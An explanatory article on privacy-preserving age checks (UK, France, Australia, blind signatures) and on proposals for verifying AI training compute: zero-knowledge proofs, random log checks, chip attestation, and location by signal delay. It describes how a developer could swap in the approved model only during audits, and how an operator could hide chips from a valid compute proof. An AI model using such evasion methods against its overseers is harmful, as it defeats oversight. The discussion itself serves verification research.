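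### Why a limit of 16 means more documents

The British government announced in June 2026 that it would ban under-16s from certain social media and expected the ban to start in spring 2027. It asked Ofcom which methods could determine whether someone was 16.

Only four of the seven methods could support age checks at 16, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom To Issue Guidance On How Age Checks At 16 Can Support* (2026): photo ID matching, bank checks, digital identity services and facial age estimation. Checks using credit cards, mobile networks or email addresses are useful only for recognising adults.

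Face scans are also less convenient for people close to the age limit. Because the software can be wrong by a year or two, a site sets the pass mark above the legal age and asks anyone whose estimated age is below it for other evidence. For a limit of 18, a site might use 25, which few middle-aged visitors would fail. For a limit of 16, the identity firm Yoti suggests 17 or 17.5, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom identifies 4 age assurance methods as highly-effective for 16 year-olds*. A 16-year-old who looks her age would fail and probably have to show photo ID. About 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 in Britain have neither a passport nor a driving licence.

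In November 2026, the government still planned to publish its first regulations for the ban by the end of the year, and Ofcom was drafting guidance for platforms.

### The Discord breach

A fallback can expose data that the main age check keeps private. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach that may have exposed government ID photos of about 70,000 users. The photos came from appeals about users' ages, which Discord had used a customer service contractor, 5CA, to review. 5CA said the incident happened outside its own systems.

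Users who passed a face scan had no reason to send in a document. Those at risk included people who had challenged a decision about their age, so an error in a check that didn't require a name could lead to a passport photo being stored in a customer service system. The trade association AVPA told Ofcom, apparently about the same breach, that the system was not designed for sensitive data and that collecting less would have reduced the damage.

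A website that receives a zero-knowledge proof of age does not hold a passport photo that could leak, but it still needs a way to check people who have no digital identity wallet. If it asks them to email passport photos, those photos could leak, as users' ID photos did at Discord.

### Double anonymity in France

France has banned showing pornography to minors since 1994, and since 2020 its criminal code has stated that a visitor's declaration of age is not enough. A 2024 law required Arcom, the audiovisual regulator, to set technical requirements for age checks after consulting the CNIL, the data protection authority. The CNIL wanted to prevent anyone from linking a person's name to the pornography they watch, because that link can reveal their sexual orientation.

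Arcom's *Deliberation No 2024-20 of 9 October 2024* (2024) lets sites offer several age checks with different levels of privacy, provided they tell visitors the level of each. At least one must provide "double anonymity". Under this rule, in force since 11 April 2025, the site is told only that it may let the visitor in, and the checker cannot tell which sites the visitor uses, according to Biometric Update's *Double blind age assurance requirement for porn sites takes effect in France*. Arcom also let sites use bank cards temporarily while they prepared.

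Separate parties can achieve this with ordinary signatures. Suppose Camille, who lives in Lyon, has a bank that already knows her birth date:

1. The site sends her phone a random number that contains nothing to identify the site.
2. The phone passes the number to the bank, without mentioning where it came from.
3. The bank sees that she is an adult and signs the number with a key it uses only for adult customers.
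4. The phone passes the signature to the site, which checks it with the bank's public key.

The site learns that its visitor is an adult customer of this bank, but not which customer. Camille's bank can tell that she had to prove her age somewhere, but it doesn't find out which site she was visiting. The phone matters because a browser that went straight from the site to the bank could reveal the site's address to the bank.

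As with batch issuance, the two can still identify Camille if they compare records, because both have seen the same number.

### A signature on a hidden number

A blind signature solves this problem without a zero-knowledge proof. The American cryptographer David Chaum invented it in the early 1980s for digital cash. The phone disguises the number before the bank signs it, then removes the disguise from the signature.

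In this example with small numbers, every result is the remainder after division by 33. The bank signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and only the bank knows that the exponent is 7. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which should give back the original number.

- The site sends 5. The phone picks a secret number, 2, and calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7. It sends 7 to the bank.
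- The bank calculates 7⁷, which leaves 28, and returns 28.
- The phone divides by its secret number and gets 14.
- The site calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

The bank has seen 7 and 28, and the site has seen 5 and 14. Comparing these numbers doesn't help them, because a different secret number would have turned some other visitor's number into the same 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and sign a hash.

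Someone can still identify Camille by comparing timestamps. If the bank signs something for her at 22:14:07 and a small site admits a single visitor two seconds later, it's easy to guess that the visitor was Camille. Her phone could collect signatures in advance, but then the numbers couldn't come from the site. The site would need a list of used numbers to prevent copying, and Camille could give her spare signatures to her 15-year-old brother. Arcom requires that people can't share their proofs, so the phone would also have to tie each proof to itself. Longfellow avoids the timing problem because the phone makes each proof without contacting the issuer.

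Privacy matters more in France because Arcom expects a new check on every visit. A check expires when the visitor leaves the site, closes the browser, lets the device go to sleep or is inactive for an hour. The site may not save the result in a user account. These rules protect children who share a computer with an adult, but they also give the checker many more requests to record. In Britain, the number of checks in Ofcom's sample peaked in August 2025 and then declined, which suggests that sites there often save the result.

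A visitor may reuse a proof if a second safeguard ties it to her, as a digital wallet does. The rules therefore allow wallet proofs but do not require them. The CNIL had already launched a demonstration of a privacy-friendly check, which it had developed with government computing experts and Olivier Blazy, the researcher who later found flaws in the EU app.

### How the largest site responded

Aylo, the company that owns Pornhub, blocked French visitors in June 2025 to protest the country's age-check rules. It restored access later that month when a Paris court suspended the rules for sites based elsewhere in the EU. In July, France's highest administrative court lifted the suspension and Aylo withdrew again. Aylo argued that the makers of phones and operating systems should check ages instead.

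Pornhub did not accept age checks even with double anonymity, but this isn't good evidence that the privacy requirement was the obstacle. The site introduced checks in Britain, which has no such requirement, and then stopped accepting new British users in February 2026. Age checks of any kind reduce a free site's traffic and advertising income, while rivals that ignore the law keep both.

Arcom called its framework a temporary solution until an effective European one exists. In November 2026, the EU's app was still a pilot in France.

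### Australia's trial and its limit on identity documents

Before Australia restricted social media, its government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial. A British testing company, the Age Check Certification Scheme, examined more than 60 products from 48 suppliers. It interviewed the suppliers, reviewed their claims, and tested products on volunteers, including school pupils. It concluded in 2025 that age checks could be private, efficient and effective, but that no single method suited every situation. It also warned that some suppliers were keeping more personal data than necessary because they expected regulators or the police to ask for it later.

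That warning is useful to anyone who writes such rules, because a cautious company will keep everything if the regulator doesn't say what evidence it will want.

Since 10 December 2025, certain social media companies have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts, according to *Under the new age restrictions* (2026) by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million.

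Australian law lets platforms ask for a government identity document only if they also offer a reasonable alternative, and they must destroy the data they collect for the check once they no longer need it. The requirement to offer an alternative also covers accredited digital identity services, so a platform can't insist on one even if it reveals only that the user is over 16. The alternative doesn't have to reveal less about the user, so a face scan or an analysis of their posts would qualify.

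### The first Australian results

Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. They had removed another 310,000 by the regulator's March report, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact*.

The effect on children was much smaller than those numbers suggest. eSafety reported that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, a decline it called modest. Both sets of figures can be right, because one child may have accounts on several platforms and some accounts may have been inactive.

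eSafety (2026) reported in March that a substantial proportion of under-16s had kept their accounts, opened new ones or passed the age checks. It was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and aimed to decide on enforcement by mid-year.

Australia's online regulator complained, among other things, that platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed, according to JURIST's *Australia online regulator reports non-compliance with social media ban* (2026). If a face scan wrongly accepted a 15-year-old one time in five and each attempt were independent, her chance of passing within five attempts would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The true figure would be lower because the software scans the same face each time, though better lighting or make-up might help her. A proof based on a signed birth date gives the same answer every time, so repeating it wouldn't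 help her pass.

But a better proof would not have fixed the main problem, which was that platforms often didn't ask for one. Most of the children who still had accounts had never had to take an age check, according to Biometric Update's summary of Ofcom's assessment. Platforms often relied instead on the age users had entered or on their own guesses.

### Is minimal disclosure required?

France requires sites to offer at least one age check that discloses minimal information, though they may offer other kinds too. Britain permits such checks but does not require them. Data protection law pushes British sites to collect less data, but Ofcom accepts either a passport photo or an anonymous token. Australia falls between the two, because platforms may not insist on official ID but may choose an alternative that still reveals a lot about the user.

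None of the three countries requires zero-knowledge proofs. France comes closest, but even there a site can meet the definition of double anonymity with a bank, a phone and an ordinary signature. It is sensible to regulate who may learn what, because such a rule can outlast any particular technique. But the regulator then has to decide whether to rely on the parties not comparing records, which is necessary with an ordinary signature and largely unnecessary with a blind one.

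All of these regulators gave some weight to minimal disclosure, but they have much better evidence on whether sites check ages than on what happens to the data. Ofcom counted checks, measured traffic and tracked children's visits to pornography sites. By July 2026 it had fined seven providers of adult sites up to £1.35 million each. It relied mostly on the sites' own answers about how long they and their contractors keep selfies and documents.

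## Proposals for proving how AI compute is used

Several laws now regulate AI models according to the amount of computing used to train them, and rely on the developer's own figure for that amount. Researchers have proposed stronger checks, ranging from zero-knowledge proofs to inspectors who work next to the chips. These checks differ in cost by a factor of many thousands, and they don't all prove the same thing.

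A regulator or treaty partner might want proof of any of these claims:

- This model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.
- These chips are in the country where their owner says they are.
- This cluster is running inference (answering users' requests with a finished model) and not training a new model.
- The model that customers use is the one that evaluators tested.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines a cluster as a group of connected AI servers. A demanding treaty might need several of these claims at once. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a treaty under which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance and carry out none in secret. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a treaty would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but nobody understands the dangers well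 enough to write that rule, so such plans use large training runs as a proxy.

### What the law accepts today

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk and gives the developer extra duties, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models in use. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission accepts an estimate, which the developer can make in either of two ways:

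- from the model: 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data
- from the hardware: the number of chips × the time they ran × their top speed × the share of that speed they reached

The developer has to believe that the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, but with an error of 30% the true figure could be 11.7 × 10^24, which is above it. The Commission can ask for documents and for access to the model, but it doesn't routinely receive data from the chips.

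California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and counts compute used for later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Large developers above it must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and can be fined up to $1 million for a false statement. The law doesn't require an outside audit or any proof of the compute figure. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26 but is no longer in force.

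A correct figure may also be less informative to a regulator than it used to be. Ansari points out that these thresholds don't count inference. A developer can stay below them by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, or using far more compute for each answer. In his example, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model tries each problem many times.

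### Proving that a run did not happen

Suppose a firm owns 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40% of that speed, the firm can reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and 10^26 in about nine and a half months. The firm tells the regulator that it trained one model this year with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and used the chips for inference the rest of the time.

Even a flawless proof of that training run would show only that the firm did at least this much training, and the regulator wants to know that it did no more. The firm therefore has to account for everything its 10,000 chips did all year, and the regulator has to be confident that the firm has no chips elsewhere.

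Many owners could be exempted from proving how they use their chips because they have too few to exceed a compute limit. For example, 1,000 H100s running nonstop at about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so on their own they couldn't exceed a limit of 10^26 in that time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes first excluding computers that are too weak for a large training run, then checking what the rest are doing.

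### Zero-knowledge proofs of training and inference

A zero-knowledge proof of training would show that a committed model came from a stated procedure applied to committed data. The circuit has to repeat every training step, in which the model makes predictions and the software calculates how much each weight contributed to the errors, then adjusts them. A proof of inference is much smaller because it covers only the calculation that turns one input into one output.

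The usual reference point is Kaizen, a 2024 system that proved complete training steps for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) saves work by proving only changes to a small set of weights added to an existing language model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) converts DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights, into a form suitable for proofs of inference. The newest system, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), proves how well a finished model scores on an auditor's test.

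| System | What one proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step of VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 17 or 31 seconds, depending on how many weights change |
| Wang | One matrix multiplication in DeepSeek-V3 | 57 hours |
| Liang and colleagues | The main operations of a 13-billion-weight model on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

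At the 15 minutes a step that Liang and colleagues give for Kaizen, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. Fine-tuning is more manageable, since proving 10,000 steps at 17 seconds each would take about two days. A laptop can check the final proof in a fifth of a second.

Wang's prover took 57 hours to prove one multiplication, which an AI chip does in a tiny fraction of a second. Wang ran the prover on an ordinary processor, and about 95% of the time went into proofs about the model's weights. Later proofs can reuse that work, so a repeat would take closer to two and a half hours. The model needs many such multiplications for each answer, and Wang gives no time for proving a complete answer. He expects graphics chips to make the prover faster by several orders of magnitude.

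Liang and colleagues got much lower times, partly by leaving out the training. Their protocol works like this:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the score, working back through the layers with sumcheck, the protocol that Google's age proof also uses.

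The developer must commit to the model's weights before seeing the test texts, so it can't tune the model to them. The auditor can use the same method to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests or has memorised a particular document. Checking the proof takes less than half a second.

The system can't show that a developer stayed below a compute limit, although the "PoT" in its name stands for "proof of training". Two models can get the same score even if one took ten times as much computing to train. Liang and colleagues say that they certify the outcome and not the process, and they consider a proof of every step impractical for large language models with current techniques.

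A rough calculation supports them. Training a model with 13 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of the EU threshold. That is 3.9 billion texts of 512 tokens. At 131 seconds per text, one machine would need about 16,000 years for the model's predictions alone, not counting the changes to its weights. Faster methods and thousands of machines would shorten this, but they would also have to handle much larger models.

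In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of proving inference. A model with only 110 weights took about 5 millionths of a second to run and 0.6 seconds to prove, more than 100,000 times as long. The overhead fell to about 300 times when they proved only one answer in a thousand and committed to the rest. An auditor who asks about a single disputed loan decision can wait 0.6 seconds for a proof, but a chatbot with millions of users can't prove every answer with this much overhead.

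Ansari rates proofs of inference as "Requires R&D", which on his scale means roughly five to ten years. He found no such product at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon. Liang and colleagues published their results a month after his September 2026 rating, but those results are not a good reason to change it, because they cover only the main operations of fairly small models and no commercial service uses them.

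### Is it the model that evaluators tested?

Proofs of inference are better suited to identifying a model than to enforcing a compute limit. If evaluators test a model and record a commitment to its weights, the developer could later prove that a customer's answer came from the same weights without revealing them.

The proof may not cover the exact model the developer runs, because proof systems handle whole numbers much more easily than the decimals that AI models use. Wang therefore converts the weights first, as do Liang and colleagues. Wang's version of DeepSeek-V3 takes up 2.5 terabytes instead of 680 gigabytes and approximates a few rare values. The proof covers only this converted copy, so the regulator would need evidence that the copy behaves like the original, or the developer would have to offer customers the copy.

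A proof about one answer also does not cover the next. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently during emissions tests than on the road. A developer could likewise use the approved model when it expects an audit and a different model otherwise. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore recommend adding evidence from the machines that run the service.

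Tracing a deployed model back to its training requires a chain of proofs in which each step starts with exactly what the previous one produced. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, divided this chain into six stages, from collecting data to removing some of it from a finished model. They found methods for several stages but no system that linked all six.

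Even if a model's weights exactly match those that were tested, the system may behave differently, because developers regularly change the instructions and filters around a model and give it new tools. Ansari notes that such additions can turn a modest model into a capable agent, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new test.

### Training logs and random checks

Random checks are a cheaper way to verify a training run. The AI researcher Yonadav Shavit set out the best-known version in 2023. It works roughly as follows:

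1. While a chip is training a model, its built-in software occasionally records a hash of the weights it is working on.
2. The firm keeps a training log with the data, the settings and regular copies of the weights, and commits to it.
3. An inspector picks some chips at random and reads the hashes they recorded.
4. The firm shows which part of the log each hash belongs to.
5. The inspector repeats a few randomly chosen parts of the training and checks that they lead from one saved copy to the next.

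Suppose our firm secretly uses 1,000 of its 10,000 chips to train a forbidden model. If the inspector reads 50 chips at random, the chance of missing all 1,000 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The firm might then try to pass off the recorded hashes as part of a harmless run, which would require inventing pieces of the log. If it invents 50 of 1,000 pieces, an inspector who repeats 60 of the 1,000 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one invented piece.

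Repeating 60 pieces takes about 6% as much compute as the original run, while a zero-knowledge proof takes many thousands of times as much. The firm can't avoid the check by guessing which pieces will be chosen, because it must commit to the log before the inspector chooses them.

Even without cheating, two runs of the same computation can give slightly different results, because chips round off decimals and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The inspector has to accept small differences without accepting invented results, which takes careful engineering.

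Secrecy is harder to preserve, because repeating part of a run requires the weights and data that the developer wants to hide. Liang and colleagues raise this objection to methods that rely on an auditor who can repeat the training. The developer and regulator could repeat part of the run in a sealed computer centre that both have inspected and that releases only a yes or no. This would disclose very little to the regulator, but both sides would have to trust the building and its equipment.

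Logs from known chips also can't reveal computing done on hidden ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. They consider it feasible to control chips in monitored buildings, because inspectors could shut a building down as a last resort, and to track new chips, because so few factories make them. As the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of these measures to fail.

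A lot of AI compute could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but located only 15% of them in specific buildings, though it looked only for large, visible sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A centre just below that size could reach the EU compute threshold in about a month.

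Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proofs of training, and three include repeating declared work. Favoring inspectors is sensible because the proofs take a lot of computation and chips can be hidden.

### Chips that report on themselves

Shavit's method already depends on chips that keep accurate records. Hardware attestation goes further and lets a chip sign a statement about what it is running. To show that a deployed model is the tested one, evaluators would first record a hash of the tested model's weights. A server would later load the deployed model's weights into a secure enclave, a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The chip would sign a hash of the loaded weights, and anyone could compare the two hashes.

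In studies collected by Scaramuzza and colleagues, inference took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long inside an enclave as outside one. Those studies used older processors and small image models, so their results are only a rough guide to the slowdown on today's AI chips.

Ansari rates attested inference as "Near-term", about two to three years away. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips already support secure enclaves, and Google rents out machines with them. But none of the four companies he studied gives customers an attestation when they use its AI models. He concludes that business decisions, not missing technology, are holding this back. That seems right for a cooperative company, but he also found that none of the 20 methods he surveyed was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

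Attestation could also help show that a cluster is running inference. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data to keep their copies of the model synchronized. Inference usually needs much smaller groups of chips. Limiting the connections between groups would greatly slow a large training run while leaving most inference unaffected, and a chip could attest that the limit is in place. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten studied include such restrictions. Inspectors could also measure network traffic and power use from outside the chip.

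Training and inference are becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, and the developer uses the successful ones to improve the model. Most of the chips may be running inference at any moment, even though the purpose is training. To tell the difference, a regulator would have to track how the outputs are used.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a more ambitious proposal. James Petrie and other researchers suggest putting a separate security processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that would show if someone had tampered with it. The processor would monitor the data going in and out and block work that broke an agreed rule. The parties could update the rule later, for example to lower a compute limit, without replacing the chips. The design could enforce a limit as well as report on it, but it remains a proposal, and the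 millions of chips already in use don't have the extra processor.

All secure hardware has physical weaknesses, so an owner with enough time, money and skill may be able to extract a chip's key or make the chip sign a false statement.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Checking where a chip is requires much less computing than checking what it does. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses trusted "landmark" servers at known locations. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Researchers have demonstrated the method with H100s.

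Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so

distance ≤ 200 km × 5 = 1,000 km.

Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from it within 10 milliseconds. The chip can't be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

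The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, since cables take detours, network equipment causes delays, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays can make an honest chip look suspicious if the nearest server is too far away. Several servers in different directions would narrow down the chip's location. Even so, the method works better for ruling out a distant country than for telling the two sides of a border apart. An extra 30 km adds only 0.3 milliseconds to the round trip, less than the ordinary variation on many networks.

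The reply must also come from the chip in question. If a smuggler could copy the chip's key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The check covers only the moment of the reply, so the server has to repeat it.

The records that cloud companies already keep are no substitute because, as Ansari notes, they show the region where a company received and routed a request but don't confirm the location of the chip that processed it.

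### What governments and companies have chosen so far

Most governments and companies have so far relied on people to check AI developers. Illinois's bill SB 315 provides for independent audits, and the September 2026 White House accord, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, provides for an outside auditor.

The accord doesn't oblige anyone to appoint one. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies, notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" introduce four layers of controls and audits. They use "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and set standards. The accord wouldn't pass the test used by the official's old committee, which could accept an agreement only if it was effective, verifiable,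 and possible to monitor and enforce.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside an AI company with the same access as an employee. They could look at the training systems and test a model during development, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The news agency ANI reported in September that Anthropic had committed to this on its own and that OpenAI had promised to do the same.

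An embedded evaluator could answer questions that no current proof covers, such as whether a reinforcement learning run counts as training or what the company plans to do next month. But the evaluator sees a lot of confidential information, which is close to the opposite of minimal disclosure. The public also has to trust the evaluator's judgement and independence.

China's regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, though this power depends on whether a company offers an AI service to the public. China has no equivalent of an embedded evaluator. The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI. In November, researchers from both countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint study of how each country could check the other's commitments.

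Governments may find it harder to agree on how much to reveal than on how to verify compute use. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. War on the Rocks warns of a similar problem with AI, because each extra check may expose valuable secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs would ease that conflict if they took less computation.

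Lawmakers have turned to technical checks mainly to verify chip location. The proposed Chip Security Act would have the US Department of Commerce require location checks for advanced AI chips. Manufacturers would also have to report credible signs that their chips had been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill doesn't specify a tracking method, so the department could choose signal delay or another method.

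The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Support for tighter controls grew in November during a scandal over Nvidia's links to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

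Nvidia has developed software that can show customers where their chips are. This is useful for a company that wants to keep track of its equipment, but installation is optional, so a smuggler would leave it off.

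## What carries over to an AI compute limit

Suppose a law forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a data centre operator wants to prove that it complied without revealing what it trained. Its chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and reach 40% of that speed in practice, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, the limit allows

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

which is about 69 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about 145 days. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that cloud providers use the same formula to report how much compute each large customer has used.

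### A valid proof with 10,000 chips missing

The operator actually has 30,000 chips and uses them all for 145 days to train one model. This example assumes, in the proof's favor, that every chip counts its own operations correctly and signs the count with its built-in key. Tamper-resistant monitoring of this kind does not exist yet, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Each chip counts about 5 × 10^21 operations.

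The operator then treats the chips as an exchange treats its customers:

1. It puts the signed counts of 20,000 chips into a Merkle sum tree and publishes the root.
2. It makes a zero-knowledge proof that every count has a valid signature from a genuine chip, that no chip appears twice, and that the counts add up to 10^26.
3. The regulator checks the proof, which passes.

| | In the proof | Left out | Actual |
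|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Compute (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

The signatures are genuine and the addition is correct, but the operator has exceeded the limit by half.

This proof would also take little compute, because the operator only has to add up 20,000 signed counts. Proving every training step is far harder, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also notes. Google's researchers needed 16.7 milliseconds to prove one signature on a Mac. At that rate, the 20,000 signatures would take less than six minutes, though hashing would add to that. A faster proof system wouldn't help here, because the problem is the list of chips.

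*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) warns that owners could secretly acquire chips and then "underclaim their total" to inspectors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes proving that nobody has used a particular set of devices to train a model above a compute limit. Such a proof would not rule out training on other devices.

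Leaving out hours is harder than leaving out chips, because the circuit can require each chip's count to cover the whole period without a gap. Petrie and colleagues also describe "compute accounting", which requires the verified work to add up to the data centre's total capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how this check would expose a developer that declares 10^25 FLOP but uses 1.5 × 10^25. The check works only if the regulator knows the total capacity, which our operator has also understated.

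### The three cases compared

Researchers on AI verification mostly look to nuclear arms control for precedents. Shavit also likens a refusal to cooperate to refusing to cooperate with a financial audit, and Ansari draws lessons from the monitoring of bank transactions, medicines and aviation. The comparison with crypto exchanges and age wallets is an argument by analogy, and these researchers do not make it.

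| | Exchange's proof of reserves | Wallet's proof of age | Operator's proof of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the input? | The exchange | A state registry or a bank | The chip for its count, the operator for the list of chips |
| Who would notice an omission? | A customer left out, if she checks | A visitor who shows nothing doesn't get in | Someone with a separate list of chips |
| How fresh is it? | Usually a monthly snapshot | New for every visit | As recent as the last signed counts |
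| Who checks? | Customers who choose to | The website, every time | A regulator or treaty partner |
| What legal effect does it have? | Usually none | It can satisfy a legal duty | None so far |

The timing of a check matters less for compute than for reserves. An exchange can borrow coins for a snapshot and return them the next day, but a chip that keeps a running count will still show a calculation months after the operator ran it.

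The regulator must still read the counts in time. With 30,000 chips, our operator passes the limit on day 97 and finishes training on day 145. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers report twice a year, so the first report might arrive after the model was complete. South Korea had exchanges check their balances every five minutes, but a weekly report is enough for compute because the 30,000 chips add only about 7% of the limit in a week.

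An AI compute limit is at a disadvantage because it may have far fewer checkers than proof of reserves. An exchange that omits accounts could be caught by any of its thousands of customers. An AI operator may face only one regulator, and if that regulator is short of staff or under political pressure, nobody else can check. On the other hand, a regulator can know every large operator by name, which would be impossible with the visitors to a website.

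### Who could notice the missing chips?

Cloud tenants are the closest match to an exchange's customers. A tenant renting 1,000 chips from the operator could look for its own usage in the Merkle tree, just as Alice looks for her 5 BTC. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that providers compare each customer's reported compute with the chip-hours on its bills.

But our operator trains its own model on the missing chips, so no tenant has a bill for them. If a tenant were training the forbidden model, it would have good reason to keep quiet. It could also use 0.75 × 10^26 FLOP at each of two providers, and both would honestly report that it was below the limit. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

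Chip makers' sales records are more promising. Suppose they show that the operator bought 30,000 chips, and an inspector asks to see 12, chosen at random by serial number. The chance that all 12 are among the 20,000 chips in the operator's proof is (2/3)^12, or less than 1%. Choosing the 12 from the operator's own list would not reveal the other 10,000 chips, because they aren't on it.

Chips are also easier to sample than customer accounts because each does a similar amount of work. An exchange can hide a large debt by leaving out its ten richest customers, but an operator that leaves out ten of 30,000 chips hides only 0.03% of its compute. The operator would have to leave out many chips to hide a significant amount of compute, which would make the omission easier to catch.

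The difficulty is keeping the records up to date. Shavit proposes a directory that links every chip to its current owner, and would hold the last recorded owner responsible if a chip went missing. The start of the supply chain is easy to watch because few factories can make sufficiently advanced chips; Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023. The later stages are harder to watch because a few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. US export filings record how many chips an exporter has shipped over time, but not how many a data centre has now.

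Inspectors can check the directory against the chips in the building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites an arms control treaty under which inspectors counted the warheads on missiles, and suggests doing something similar with chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that an operator might keep chips in a secret room or move them during the visit. It proposes checking the building's design and searching areas that supposedly contain no chips.

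Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers to stand in for servers that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

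An inspector could use cryptography to tell a real server from an empty replica by switching the server on and sending its chip a random number to sign. A replica couldn't produce the signature. The check requires a key that the maker put in the chip and an inspector who insists on using it, but no elaborate proof.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips by post to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This would test whether the owner really has the chips, much as a customer's withdrawal tests whether an exchange really has the coins. Sending the chips shouldn't disrupt a data centre much, since one study found that about 0.45% of chips need replacing every year anyway.

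Employees might also notice, because anyone who helps install or repair 10,000 chips could ask why the chips aren't on the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer spread its training over many small sites.

### What a power meter can and cannot show

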